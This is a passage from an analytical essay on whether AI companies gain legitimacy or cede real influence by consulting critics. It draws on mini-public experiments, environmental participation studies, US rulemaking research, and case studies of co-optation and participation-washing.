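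Germann and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Ireland with 1,309 people. They asked respondents whether the country should introduce a basic income of €200 a week, then described a decision that always went against the respondent's answer. A third read that no mini-public had been involved, a third that one had recommended the final decision, and a third that one had taken the respondent's side and been overruled. Half of each group read that parliament had made the final decision, and half that voters had made it in a referendum.

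A mini-public raised acceptance by 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 10 when its advice was followed. When its advice was overruled, it had no significant effect on acceptance but still raised perceived fairness by 0.45. The table converts the results of both experiments to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Scenario | Change in fairness | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium: government follows all the advice | +10.7 | +7.5 |
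| Belgium: government follows none of it | −10.7 | −8.8 |
| Ireland: final decision follows the advice | +9.6 | +5.8 |
| Ireland: final decision goes against it | +4.5 | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Ireland: referendum instead of parliament | +14.9 | +11.7 |

The experiments produced fairly similar results for advice that the authorities follow, but they differ on whether ignored advice backfires or merely fails to help. The most likely reason is that their comparison groups differed. In the Irish experiment, Germann and colleagues told all respondents at the start that a citizens' assembly might consider the question, so those who then read that no assembly had taken part knew that the authorities could have held one. The Belgian experiment used politics as usual for comparison, without suggesting to that group that an assembly was possible. If people resent the authorities for passing up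 an assembly, an overruled one will look harmless by comparison. Neither team tested this explanation.

Familiarity with mini-publics may also have played a part. Flanders had much less experience of them than Ireland, where governments had already acted on some assemblies' proposals and dropped others, so Irish respondents may have been less surprised to see advice rejected.

The fact that all the Irish respondents lost is a poor explanation for the weaker backlash there. In Belgium, acceptance of a decision that ignored the mini-public seemed to fall most among people who disliked the measures chosen, so a sample made up entirely of losers should have shown a stronger backlash. But the assembly had sided with the Irish losers before it was overruled, which may have consoled them somewhat. It does not seem to matter who overruled the assembly, since Germann and colleagues found no significant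 difference between parliament and a referendum.

Which comparison fits an AI company depends on whether people expect to be consulted. If its rivals consult the public, a company that refuses might stand out, as in the Irish experiment. The Belgian comparison is closer for decisions where nobody expects to be consulted, such as the choice of a model's training data. In those cases, asking for advice and then rejecting it could leave the company worse off than not asking.

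### Real and apparent influence

Hirschl and Hudson provide the strongest evidence that a process can gain legitimacy without giving anyone real influence. Earlier research had found that public participation rarely changes the text of new constitutions much, yet governments routinely invite it when they write one. Hirschl and Hudson ran two experiments in six countries to learn why participation might still help, interviewing each participant twice.

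In one of the experiments, people in Australia, Britain, Ireland and Switzerland read five articles of an imaginary constitution, on subjects such as the right to life and term limits for legislators. Some also voted on how to change each article. In a second interview, they read a revised text. The revisions all matched a participant's votes, all went against them or were random, depending on the group. Another group did not vote but read about the feedback the public had sent in and how the drafters were using it.

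Across the two experiments, taking part had little effect on support for the constitution, but signs of a fair process could raise it significantly. Hirschl and Hudson conclude that participation can increase support however little it affects the text, because support depends on the process appearing fair. This finding supports the sceptics much more than the Belgian and Irish results do, since it suggests that an authority can gain legitimacy from consulting people without letting them influence the decision.

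All three experiments are nonetheless consistent with people seeing a decision as more legitimate when they believe the public influenced it, whether or not it actually did. People who read that the drafters were using public feedback had reason to believe the feedback had influence, while the Belgian respondents whose government ignored the mini-public had been told that it had none. The belief can also be mistaken. Someone who read only the Berlin government's announcement about its climate assembly, for example, could not have known how few of the recommendations had changed a decision.

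### From survey respondents to critics of AI

Survey respondents read about the process minutes before they judge it, and many still get basic facts wrong. In the Irish experiment, 22 per cent could not correctly say afterwards whether a mini-public had been involved, and 40 per cent got the final decision wrong. Real consultations are easier to miss because people come across them among other news. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 prepared the way for legal abortion and received wide coverage, yet a survey that Germann and colleagues cite found that about a third of voters had never heard of it. Few people are likely to know that an AI company has an expert council, let alone what it advised.

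When few people find out whether a company followed its advisers' recommendations, following them gains it little public support, and rejecting even their main request loses it little. The company can still tell legislators or journalists that it consulted experts. None of these experiments shows whether legislators and journalists are as easily impressed as the general public, or more likely to ask what came of the advice.

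Committed critics may also react differently from ordinary citizens. In Ireland, the effects were about the same for people with strong and weak opinions on basic income, which suggests that a strong opinion alone doesn't make people indifferent to procedure. But reporting a strong opinion in a survey is very different from spending years campaigning against a technology. Mini-publics made a difference only to Irish respondents who distrusted politicians, which fits the Korean finding about anti-elite views. Many critics of AI companies also distrust those companies, so they might respond especially well to a process that gave power to outsiders. They might also be the first to notice if the process gave outsiders no power.

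Almost all the experiments describe a single decision and measure reactions immediately. Hirschl and Hudson interviewed people twice, but they used the second interview to finish the scenario, not to check whether an earlier effect had lasted. Germann and colleagues warn that a government which repeatedly overrules citizens might face a backlash that one refusal doesn't provoke. An AI company's advisory council meets repeatedly, so its members and anyone who follows its work can track how often the company overrules it.

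Studies of real constitutions give mixed results. Hirschl and Hudson cite research in Uganda that found that taking part did not make people see the constitution as more legitimate. In Tunisia, participants supported the 2014 constitution more than other people did, but people who already liked it may have been more inclined to take part.

S3 is therefore too general. Consultation can make a decision more acceptable, but often only if people believe that the participants influenced it. When they can see that the authority ignored the advice, the gain in acceptance disappears or turns into a loss. This is a problem for the sceptical argument because, according to S2, decision-makers reject any change that would require them to give up much. If the public notices those rejections, a decision-maker can't rely on consultation alone to win acceptance and may have to make real concessions. Legitimacy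 would then depend partly on influence, so the two aren't alternatives.

The sceptics' argument still holds when the public can't see what happened in the consultation. A company may announce a few cheap changes as proof that it listened and not mention the expensive one it rejected. To catch this, outsiders need to know what the critics asked for as well as what they got.

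## When participation changes decisions: evidence from environmental policy and rulemaking

Judging whether consultation works in general requires records of hundreds of processes, including some that gave outsiders a lot of power and some that gave them none. AI has too few so far. Environmental policy has far more, because governments have spent decades involving residents, companies and campaigners in decisions about rivers, land, waste and roads. Researchers have published descriptions of over 2,000 cases, and a group based mainly at Leuphana University in Lüneburg, Germany, has compared about 300 of them. The group's results are relevant to S1, the premise that whoever consults critics keeps control of the decision, and to E1 and E2, which hold that critics have information or blocking power and that engagement lets them use it to change the decision.

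### Turning case studies into numbers

A case study can explain why one council changed a plan, but its author decided what to describe and how. The case-survey method makes case studies comparable by having trained readers score each one on the same list of questions. Researchers then use regressions to estimate how an outcome varies with one factor while holding the others constant.

To build the database described in *Learning in participatory environmental governance*, Newig, Jager and colleagues (2019) searched for studies published up to 2014 in English, German, French or Spanish, and limited the search to Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They found 639 cases with enough detail to score and drew 307 at random. Three people read each case separately and scored it on 259 variables, most of them on a scale from 0 to 4. The readers met to correct mistakes but did not have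 to agree. The researchers then averaged the scores, giving more weight to those based on better information.

The scheme splits participation into three dimensions:

- **Intensity of communication:** how much information passed between organisers and participants, and how far they held a real dialogue.
- **Delegated power:** how far the design of the process let participants develop and determine the decision.
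- **Representation:** how closely the participants mirrored the interests in the wider public.

*Pathways to implementation*, a 2020 article by Jager, Newig, Challies and Kochskämper, gives examples of how formats for participation scored on delegated power. Hearings and consultation forums scored low, advisory groups fell in between, and round tables, working groups and steering groups scored high. Kochskämper (2021) reprinted the article in *Understanding Learning in Water Governance*.

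The main outcome is the "environmental standard" of the final plan, permit or agreement, rated on a scale from −4 to 4. Zero means that the decision leaves the existing trend unchanged, 4 is the best result anyone could have achieved with the knowledge of the time, and −4 is the worst. If a river was already getting cleaner, a plan that only lets that trend continue scores zero. This comes close to measuring influence as a difference, but the baseline is the existing trend rather than the decision the same agency would have made without outsiders.

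Researchers tend to write about processes that were novel, successful or bitterly contested, and few study permits that were issued without controversy. Kochskämper and co-authors searched theses and reports as well as journals to avoid collecting only success stories, and they got much the same results when they left out the cases they knew only from such reports. But that check can't account for the many processes that nobody described.

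The scores also depend on judgement. The three readers' ratings were fairly consistent, with a reliability of 0.79 where 1 is perfect, but all three read the same text. If its author admired the process, that admiration may have influenced all their ratings. Newig and colleagues raise a similar concern that people who enjoyed a trusting, cooperative process may credit it with more environmental benefit than it had. They think the distortion is small because most case-study authors assessed the text of the agreement themselves rather than relying on participants' opinions.

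### Delegated power and the agency that grants it

S1 holds for many of these processes, but not all. Delegated power averaged 1.90 out of 4 and varied widely, so a good number of public authorities did share the decision. The true average is probably lower, because scholars have more reason to write about an authority that gave power away than about one that held a routine hearing.

Authorities that shared more power also tended to reach environmentally stronger decisions. Kochskämper and co-authors estimated a standardized direct coefficient of 0.32, meaning that when delegated power was one standard deviation higher (about 1.1 points on its scale), the environmental standard was about a third of a standard deviation higher, or roughly 0.4 points. This is a modest shift on a scale from −4 to 4, but the average decision in the sample was only 0.85 points better than the existing trend. Newig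 and colleagues used a different model and found a smaller coefficient, 0.21.

Neither model accounted for the agency's original goals, and those could explain the whole pattern. An agency determined to protect a wetland might let conservationists write a strict plan that it would have adopted anyway. A database of such agencies would show a strong link between participation and environmental protection even if no participant had ever changed a decision.

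The group therefore also had its readers score the agency's own goals. In the conference paper *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?*, Jager, Challies and colleagues (2019) reported high correlations between participation and environmental standards, but most of these largely disappeared after controlling for those goals. Authorities that wanted strong protection also tended to run more participatory processes. Delegated power still made a significant difference. The only forms of communication that still predicted stronger decisions were demanding ones such as deliberation, in which participants exchange reasons and may change their minds.

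The results of the team's fuller 2023 analysis, which covers 305 cases from 22 democracies, are more favorable to participation. All three dimensions were related to the environmental standard even after the researchers controlled for the agency's goals. Delegated power was the most consistent predictor. Intensity of communication predicted stronger provisions for conservation but not for environmental health, which means protecting people from pollution and similar hazards.

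| Analysis | Controls for agency's goals | Delegated power | Communication | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newig and colleagues, 2019 | No | 0.21 | 0.07 (not significant) | −0.10 (not significant) |
| *Pathways to implementation*, 2020 | No | 0.32, direct | 0.10, indirect | 0.04, indirect (not significant) |
| Conference paper, 2019 | Yes | Significant | Only sophisticated forms such as deliberation | Depends on who takes part |
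| Fuller analysis, 2023 | Yes | Steadiest predictor | Conservation only | Significant |

All four analyses draw on almost the same cases, so their results differ mainly because of how the researchers defined their variables and built their models. The results for communication and representation seem to depend on those choices. Delegated power matters in all four analyses, which makes it the most credible finding.

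This evidence still doesn't prove that handing over power causes better decisions. The control for the agency's goals is imperfect because readers had to infer those goals from the same case studies as everything else. An agency may also share power mainly when it expects to like the result or when little is at stake. And participants sometimes get power because they could have stopped the project anyway, as in Philadelphia, where community leaders won theirs by threatening to protest. In such cases, a high score for delegated power partly reflects blocking power that participants already had. E1 and E2 would both be true, but an agency that gave seats to people who couldn't have blocked anything might not get the same result.

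The database can't settle whether critics do better inside a process or outside it, because it excludes referendums, as well as protests that involved no constructive attempt at a collective decision. It compares more and less participatory ways of deciding, so it doesn't test S4, the claim that joining a process relieves the pressure for larger changes.

### Who holds the power

Participants' attitude to the environment was another strong predictor in the 2023 analysis, though its strength varied considerably between contexts. Attitudes should matter if participants shape decisions, because a steering group of conservationists will use the same delegated power very differently from a steering group of gravel companies. In the conference paper, Jager and colleagues found that decisions were weaker where stakeholders who wanted to exploit a resource were better represented. Better representation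 of citizens, civil society or private companies as such made no significant difference to conservation, but better representation of citizens was associated with stronger protection of health.

So the benefit of delegated power is an average over the people who happened to receive it in these cases. For someone who wants a stricter decision, who participates may matter as much as how much power they get. An authority can exploit this by giving a lot of power to people who already agree with it.

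The evidence is more mixed for disputes over where to put an unwanted facility, such as a waste site. Jager and colleagues found that decisions in these cases tended to have stronger environmental provisions when citizens were represented. But *From Participation to Policy-Making*, another conference paper from the same group, by Challies, Newig and colleagues, found that politicians were less likely to adopt a participatory process's recommendations when particular interests had to be weighed against wider benefits. The findings are compatible, because citizens can strengthen a decision even when politicians reject much of what they recommend. Politicians may also have good reason to reject recommendations if residents are asking them to move the burden to somebody else.

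### What participants know

The other asset in E1, besides blocking power, is information. In Denver, residents' knowledge of local shops changed the plan. Newig and colleagues tested whether this happens regularly. People in the processes they studied learned more from one another than the decisions reflected. On the scale from 0 to 4, deliberation among participants averaged 1.74 and growth in their knowledge and skills 1.69, but the use of new local knowledge or new solutions in the decision averaged only 1.09.

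Processes with more intensive communication produced decisions that used less new knowledge (a coefficient of −0.22), once the researchers had accounted for the quality of deliberation and for structured methods of gathering and combining knowledge, such as professional facilitation. The coefficient was 0.35 for the structured methods and 0.21 for delegated power. The researchers suggest that unstructured communication may turn into groupthink, political positioning or a series of people voicing their own concerns.

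Learning did not predict stronger environmental decisions either. In a model that contained only the three measures of learning, deliberation had a coefficient of 0.29. When Newig and colleagues added features of the process and its context, the coefficient fell to 0.04. None of the learning measures remained significant, while delegated power, trust and the participants' willingness to cooperate were significant. The researchers describe the result as contrary to all their expectations.

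This result does not prove that information is useless. Deliberation is so closely tied to the design of the process that a regression has trouble separating their effects. The measure of trust includes trust that grew during the process, so controlling for it may remove part of deliberation's effect. "New knowledge" in this study mostly means local and informal knowledge and excludes published expert knowledge, so a critical study that a toxicologist brought to a hearing would barely count. The evidence is weaker for the informational half of E1 than for the half about power, but the test did not cover all the information critics might have.

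Studies that rely on participants' own assessments tend to be more encouraging. Plummer, Dzyundzyak and colleagues (2017), in *How do environmental governance processes shape evaluation of outcomes by stakeholders?*, surveyed 66 people involved in running four biosphere reserves, two in Canada and two in Sweden. Those who had taken part in more activities rated the process more highly, and people who gave the process higher ratings also thought its results were better. Learning seemed to explain this connection better than the quality of collaboration did. But managers had chosen the respondents, and the study measured results only by the respondents' impressions. People who have spent years working on a reserve and learned a lot there have a motive to believe that it works. The contrast with the Leuphana findings suggests that an AI company shouldn't treat its advisers' satisfaction as evidence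 that their advice has improved safety.

### From a strong text to a change in practice

Some participatory processes end in a recommendation, which a parliament, council or agency then has to turn into a binding decision. In their initial results, Challies and colleagues found that the binding decisions were slightly less favourable to the environment than the proposals behind them. This is an example of S1, but the small size of the difference matters, because a decision-maker who accepted only changes that required no sacrifice would have weakened the proposals much more. The one factor they tested that clearly predicted a close match between proposal and decision was how thoroughly the organisers had drawn on what participants knew. Information may therefore help a proposal get adopted largely unchanged, even if it doesn't make the proposal stricter.

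A binding decision also has to be carried out. Kochskämper and co-authors traced a path from participation to implementation with a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions in which the outcome of one becomes a cause in the next. Where participants had more power, their views tended to converge, meaning that they resolved conflicts, built trust and found solutions that benefited everyone (coefficient 0.29). Where views converged, stakeholders were much more likely to accept the decision (0.51), and where they accepted it, governments and others were somewhat more likely to carry it out (0.22).

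The strength of the whole path is the product of the three coefficients, 0.29 × 0.51 × 0.22, or about 0.03. Participants' power therefore had almost no effect on implementation by this route. The researchers also found no direct effect of convergence or participants' learning on implementation. The model explained only 8 per cent of the variation in implementation. Poor information may have hidden some of the effect, because many case studies end soon after the decision and the readers had to judge whether people would "most probably" carry it out.

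The link between acceptance and implementation is small, but it is evidence against treating legitimacy as a mere by-product. People who accept a rule resist it less and sometimes help apply it. However, these figures don't measure environmental conditions such as water quality. The environmental standard describes the text of a decision, and the implementation score describes conduct. Even the strongest result, for delegated power, concerns only the first of the three levels at which critics can change a safety outcome.

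### Comments on American regulations

Most engagement delegates no power at all, so it matters whether comments alone can move a decision. American federal agencies provide a good test. Before issuing most regulations, an agency must publish a draft and invite written comments from anyone who cares to send them. It must respond to the significant ones when it issues the final rule, which opponents can challenge in court. Lawyers call this notice-and-comment rulemaking. (Agencies occasionally bargain over the draft with the affected groups beforehand, which is negotiated rulemaking.)

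In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied about 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and the nearly 1,700 comments on them. They recorded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation and compared this with how each rule changed between its draft and final versions. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters asked for, but did not appear to do so for other commenters. The influence of business grew with its share of the comments.

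This is evidence for E2, since comments seem to have changed decisions that the agency alone controlled. But it gives critics of an industry little reason for optimism. Businesses can afford lawyers and engineers who know what a rule will cost and which clauses might fail in court, so their comments often combine both of the assets in E1. An agency that gives way may be correcting a real mistake, avoiding a lawsuit or simply favouring a powerful group, and we can't tell which by comparing drafts.

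Not every study has found this. Marissa Golden, in *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), looked at eleven rules and found no undue influence by business, although businesses sent many of the comments. The rules that Yackee and Yackee studied were fairly obscure, with fewer than 60 comments each on average. A rule that makes the news may attract different commenters and put the agency under different pressure.

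Comparing a draft with the final rule also misses any influence on the draft itself. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, 2011) examined 90 federal standards for toxic air pollutants and found that industry had far more informal contact with the agency than public-interest groups did before the drafts appeared. If those contacts had already weakened a draft, the changes made during the comment period understate industry's influence. The comparison can also miss the influence of an environmental group that persuades an agency to keep a strict draft, because the rule doesn't change.

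### What carries over to AI

Among AI disputes, those over data centres most resemble the environmental cases. A public body decides, the harms are local and fairly visible, and residents know things about their wells, roads and power cuts that a developer from another state may not. Residents with real power would probably get stricter conditions. The ballots of November 2026 fit that expectation, although the Leuphana group excluded referendums from its database. As with other unwanted facilities, officials who want the tax revenue may well disregard a residents' forum's recommendations if its members have no vote on the result.

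The environmental evidence applies much less well to decisions about AI models, partly because companies make those decisions. An environmental agency usually has a legal duty to protect something, while a company has to sell a product. Agencies' own goals still explained much of how strict their decisions were. If goals matter as much inside companies, whether a company already wants to be careful will predict its safety rules better than the number of critics it consults.

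Critics of AI companies also lack much of the information that gave residents their advantage in Denver. Workers, patients and teachers may know better than a developer how a system fails in use, and independent researchers can test a model once it is public. Before release, though, the company has the model, the test results and the staff who understand them. A panel with a veto over the launch would have to judge the danger largely from evidence the company chose to provide. But it could use the veto to get more evidence, by refusing to approve the launch until outside testers had examined the model, much as the Philadelphia leaders first used their power to get time to read the application. An advisory council could ask for the same access, but the company could refuse and launch anyway.

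Even scoring the results would be hard. The readers who scored cases for the environmental database could work out roughly where a river or forest was heading and how much a plan might have improved it. Nobody can do that with much confidence for the risk that an AI system escapes human control. Readers who disagreed about the probability, as the two camps in the argument over the 2023 pause letter did, would give the same rule very different scores. Harms such as biased hiring decisions are easier to count, if the employer or the developer releases the data.

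Engagement over AI also varies little in how much power it delegates. Most of it is consultation, and even OpenAI's expert council would fall around the middle of the scale at best. Researchers can't estimate the effect of a large transfer of power from these cases because almost none involved one. The environmental evidence gives a reason to try it, but the prediction for AI is an extrapolation.

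The rulemaking studies may apply more directly to AI, because legislatures and regulators now ask for comments on AI rules in much the same way, as the European Commission did with drafts of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The companies that a rule would bind can usually say in detail what each clause would cost them. Critics who can't match that detail, or who see the text only after officials have discussed it with the industry, are at a disadvantage even when they have the right to comment.

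## Co-optation and token participation

A critic can comment on a draft regulation and keep campaigning against it, but joining an advisory council is a bigger commitment. Members may start raising their objections only in private, and their followers may begin to question their loyalty. S4, the premise that greater acceptance weakens the pressure for costlier changes, depends largely on how often joining has these effects.

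### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave co-optation its classic definition in 1949, in a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). The agency, which Congress had created in 1933 to develop a poor region of the American South, controlled river land, hydroelectric power and fertiliser production. It decided to work through existing institutions in the valley, which could help or obstruct it, and called this its grass-roots policy.

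Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, quotes the definition of co-optation as "the process of absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" of an organisation to avert threats to its stability or existence. An organisation uses formal co-optation when it needs people to see its authority as legitimate, or needs an orderly way of reaching them. It uses informal co-optation to accommodate groups that already have power over its work.

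Absorbing outsiders can also change the organisation. The TVA made concessions to the local leaders it brought in. Its farm programme, for example, relied on the region's agricultural colleges and their allies among established farmers, who pressed the agency to keep less of the land around its reservoirs in public ownership. These groups had the power to block the TVA before it invited them in, which is probably why they changed it. By the same reasoning, an AI company might make concessions to a union or a state regulator it brought into its planning, but it would absorb an academic on its advisory council much more easily.

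The word now usually has a narrower meaning. Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, define co-opting as absorbing opponents through apparently cooperative practices that give them no new advantages. They say the opponents then stop looking credible and independent, and so lose political relevance. On this account, S4 doesn't require critics to fall silent, because an adviser who keeps objecting is still less of a threat once former supporters stop listening.

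### Four outcomes that look alike

A critic who goes quiet has not necessarily been co-opted. Suppose a researcher joins an AI company's council to demand that the company delay a new model, then drops the demand after seeing unpublished test results. The results may have been reassuring, or the researcher may have become reluctant to embarrass colleagues, and outsiders cannot tell which. The table separates co-optation from three other outcomes that people often confuse with it.

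| Outcome | Decision | Opposition | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-optation | Stays much the same | Weakens | Would the critics revive their demand if they lost their seats and learned nothing new? |
| Honest persuasion | May stay the same | Weakens | Would the same evidence convince a similar critic who had no seat to lose? |
| Tokenism | Stays the same | May continue or grow | Could any advice have changed the decision? |
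| Disappointing compromise | Changes at a real cost to the decision-maker | Continues on some points | Did the decision-maker give up something it had planned and wanted to keep? |

Tokenism, the middle of Arnstein's ladder, describes how little power participants have, while co-optation describes what happens to their opposition. A token seat may co-opt the person who takes it, or make them angrier. If the decision-maker gave up something it valued in a compromise, the critics got a change and S2 was false in that case, even if both sides complain and campaigners take this as proof that their negotiators sold out.

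These tests are hard to apply when the evidence is secret. The researcher in the example can't show anyone the results, so even a sincere change of mind will look suspicious. Shared loyalties also make the tests hard to apply. Representatives of Brazil's rural movements took part in President Lula's government in the early 2000s, and land distribution worsened while the number of new settlements fell. This looks like co-optation, but the representatives may instead have believed in the government's wider project and shared its worry about keeping the country governable.

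### Participation-washing

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned AI researchers against "participation-washing", the use of participation to make an exploitative or one-sided process look democratic. They pointed to other fields, where international development agencies had used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes and some technology designers had turned to it when they expected the public to resist a product.

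Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes labelling images, moderating content and solving the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. Much of this work improves AI systems without the consent of the people doing it, and often without pay. Participation as consultation consists of short projects in which designers ask various groups for their views. Participation as justice requires a lasting partnership, in which communities help decide "if and how a model should be built", as *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) puts it. Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company selling AI products can offer such a partnership.

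An organiser can protect its plans from a consultation by choosing the question. People who are asked how a company should introduce a system can give thoughtful answers without ever getting to say whether the company should introduce it at all. Some narrowing is unavoidable because participants have limited time, but it becomes a way of controlling the result when it removes the option that critics care about most.

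Choosing the participants can have the same effect. In *Going public* (2023), a study based on interviews at commercial AI labs, two interviewees said that companies often assemble subject experts instead of lay people. Experts can spot technical mistakes that most people would miss, so this need not be cynical. But a company that chooses its own experts can leave out those who would oppose the product altogether. Two interviewees also named participation-washing as an obstacle, so at least some company staff know the criticism.

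The timing of consultation also matters. Sloane and colleagues note that when cities make workshops a condition of planning permission, the workshops can become a performance in which experts ignore what people tell them. A late consultation can still improve details, and it misleads people only if the organiser implies that the main decision is still open. Consultation can also become outdated as a product spreads. A company might ask teachers about a tutoring system and later sell the same technology to prisons without consulting inmates.

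Critics who answer consultations do unpaid work too. A charity may spend weeks finding faults in a company's draft safety policy, giving the company free corrections. Large firms can pay specialists to attend every meeting, so a process that pays no one will tend to lose its poorest participants first. Sloane and colleagues recommend that companies ask for consent, allow people to opt out and pay those who contribute.

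Confidentiality is the mechanism most closely tied to S4. Companies have some good reasons for it, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping dangerous test results from people who would misuse them. But an adviser who has promised secrecy may be unable to tell the public that the company rejected a warning, while the company can still announce that it consulted the adviser. The public learned from a newspaper report that OpenAI's well-being council had unanimously opposed "Adult Mode". Had that opposition stayed secret, the council's existence might have reassured people about the product.

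### Two European citizens' panels

In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) describe several of these mechanisms in two mini-publics. They attended every session of both, interviewed organisers, talked to participants and catalogued the experts. The European Commission convened the first, in which 150 citizens from across the EU discussed virtual worlds over three weekends in early 2023. In the second, 60 Belgians discussed AI in early 2024 as part of Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU.

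The Commission asked its panel for a vision, principles and measures to guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". The question presupposed that Europe should develop them. The briefing document's first example of a benefit was trying on clothes while shopping online, listed before any medical or educational use. Organisers of the Belgian panel likewise asked how AI should develop in Europe, and stressed that Europe was falling behind the United States and China.

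The virtual worlds panel began with collages of ideal and nightmarish futures, before participants knew much about the subject. Participants sent questions to a committee of experts, whose answers came at the end of the weekend, alongside comic answers from an improvised theatre group. During the last weekend, one participant was still asking for a definition of the metaverse, the shared virtual world that technology companies were then promoting. Commission staff were most heavily represented among the experts, followed by academics, then company representatives and consultants. A manager from the carmaker Renault spoke as an expert, and the organisers showed a promotional film about Renault's virtual factory without offering a critical view.

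The organisers of the AI panel provided no introductory briefing, but circulated a list of books and films that included works by Microsoft's president and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, as well as science fiction. More than 40 experts took part, mainly from research, consulting and business. Trade unions and digital rights campaign groups were absent. When a participant remarked that a discussion of AI in warfare kept mentioning Ukraine but not Israel's use of the technology, a moderator interrupted and moved on, though the expert briefly acknowledged the point later. The organisers thought participants had been too critical of AI in the early sessions, so they changed the choice of experts for the last one to restore what they saw as balance. Petit and Oleart had not heard any expert attack the technology outright.

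Both panels produced results close to existing EU policy. More than a quarter of the 23 recommendations on virtual worlds concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market. Only one mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies, ranking them below rewards. The Belgian panel's texts referred to concerns about AI's risks 14 times, but its proposals focused on Europe's place in a global race and called for private investment, low taxes and partnerships between governments and companies.

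The panels had little visible effect on policy. A July 2023 Commission paper on virtual worlds mostly kept the citizens' input separate and cited their recommendations where these supported its own points. The EU's institutions agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, two months before the Belgian panel opened. The panel was still in time for its official purpose, which was to inspire the EU's next five-year agenda, but its organisers also called it a "message to society, not just political players".

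Petit and Oleart call this "citizenwashing", creating the illusion that an authority acts for a representative group of people while ruling out serious consideration of what those people say. Co-optation usually means absorbing organised critics, but the panels put randomly chosen citizens where unions or campaign groups might have been. This could weaken critics in a way S4 doesn't mention, by letting officials claim that ordinary people, once informed, want something else. Petit and Oleart did not measure whether anyone campaigned less as a result.

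### Agreement and manipulation

A panel may endorse government policy because its members support it. Many Europeans want investment and jobs, and some would still want them after hearing from digital rights groups. Petit and Oleart accept that agreement with existing policy is not a problem in itself, but they distrust it here because large technology companies had lobbied heavily on the policies concerned. However, lobbying can explain how a policy came about without explaining why the 60 Belgians on the panel supported it.

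Petit and Oleart also had no panel run in a different way to compare with these two. In Belgium they could follow only the French-speaking working groups, although they compared notes with other observers and found similar arguments in the Dutch-speaking ones. They write as critics of the EU's pro-business approach, and someone who favours that approach might have watched the same sessions and thought the participants reached sensible conclusions.

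Missions Publiques, the consultancy that organised both panels, also organised the French climate convention, whose members demanded much more than the government would accept. Its methods therefore don't always produce modest demands. The convention's question was also narrow, but it took a 40 per cent cut in emissions as given and asked how to achieve it, which pushed members towards ambitious proposals. This fits the idea that the question given to a panel matters a great deal, but climate and AI differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

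A better test would draw two panels at random from the same population. One would consider the organisers' question and hear from the organisers' experts. The other would be free to reject the technology and would hear from unions and rights groups as well as companies. If both recommended more investment, the charge that framing had produced the result would be much weaker. If they disagreed, framing would clearly matter, but people would still have to argue about which version was fairer.

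The change of experts on the Belgian panel is troubling even without such a test. Organisers who respond to scepticism by looking for more favourable speakers are trying to influence the conclusion, whether or not they succeed. The change would be defensible if the earlier speakers had been one-sided against AI, but Petit and Oleart's account suggests that they already leaned in its favour.

### Who counts as a stakeholder

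Governments can also claim to have listened without holding a panel. *Who's at stake?* (Taylor, Vollmer and colleagues, 2025) examined 194 technology policy documents that British public bodies published between 2017 and the start of 2023. It compared how the documents used the word "stakeholder" with the sources they cited.

The word "stakeholders" appeared in 141 of the documents. Of those, 81 per cent used it at least once without describing who the stakeholders were, and only 46 per cent named a particular type. The documents used plain "stakeholders" 703 times, while each more specific or qualified usage, such as "key stakeholders" or "a range of stakeholders", appeared between 109 and 146 times. Documents about business were the most likely to specify whom they meant. Official responses to consultations used the word especially often, but mostly without saying whose views they were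 reporting, so a critic who had answered one of these consultations would find it hard to tell whether "stakeholders" included them.

| Source cited | Share of all citations |
|---|---|
| UK government | 50.4% |
| Industry | 15% |
| Academia | 13% |
| Media | 8% |
| Civil society | 7% |
| Foreign governments and international bodies | 6% |

Industry therefore received about twice as many citations as civil society (such as charities and campaign groups). But reports on health and social questions drew more on academics and civil society, and those by the Children's Commissioner relied heavily on civil society and never used the word "stakeholder". Taylor and colleagues also found that outside sources tended to appear in early research reports but less often in later documents. UK government sources made up 58 per cent of the citations in the National AI Strategy and 79 per cent in the action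 plan that followed a year later.

Citations are a rough guide to influence. An official may cite a company's report to disagree with it, or change a clause because of a charity's letter without mentioning it. Some of the cited academics may also be critics of the industry. The study left out the responses that people sent to consultations, so it can't show how much criticism officials received and ignored. It does show that a reader can learn little from an official statement that the government consulted stakeholders. Such a statement is almost impossible to check, so a government can use it to get credit for listening.

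### A council that failed and a member that left

Google's attempt to create an outside AI ethics council is a counterexample to S4. The company announced eight members in March 2019. Over 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. Inviting outsiders increased the pressure on the company instead of relieving it. But the protest was about who should sit on the council, and ending the council did not require Google to change any AI product.

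Access Now, an international digital rights group, belonged for over a year to the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had founded in 2016 to discuss good practice with researchers and campaigners. It resigned in October 2020, saying that it had not seen the partnership change the attitudes of its member companies and that civil society's role there was shrinking. That complaint describes tokenism well, but membership had evidently not co-opted Access Now, which was by then campaigning for bans on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance.

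Resigning can protect a group's credibility and warn others, but it works only once. And if the most dissatisfied members keep resigning, the body they leave will be made up of people who are easier to please, even if nobody set out to select agreeable people.

These two cases show that S4 is not a general law, but not how often it holds. Public resignations and collapsed councils attract attention, while a campaigner who joins a committee and gradually stops making demands usually doesn't. To test S4 properly, researchers would have to follow similar groups over time, some inside a process and some outside, and record what each demanded and how hard it campaigned.

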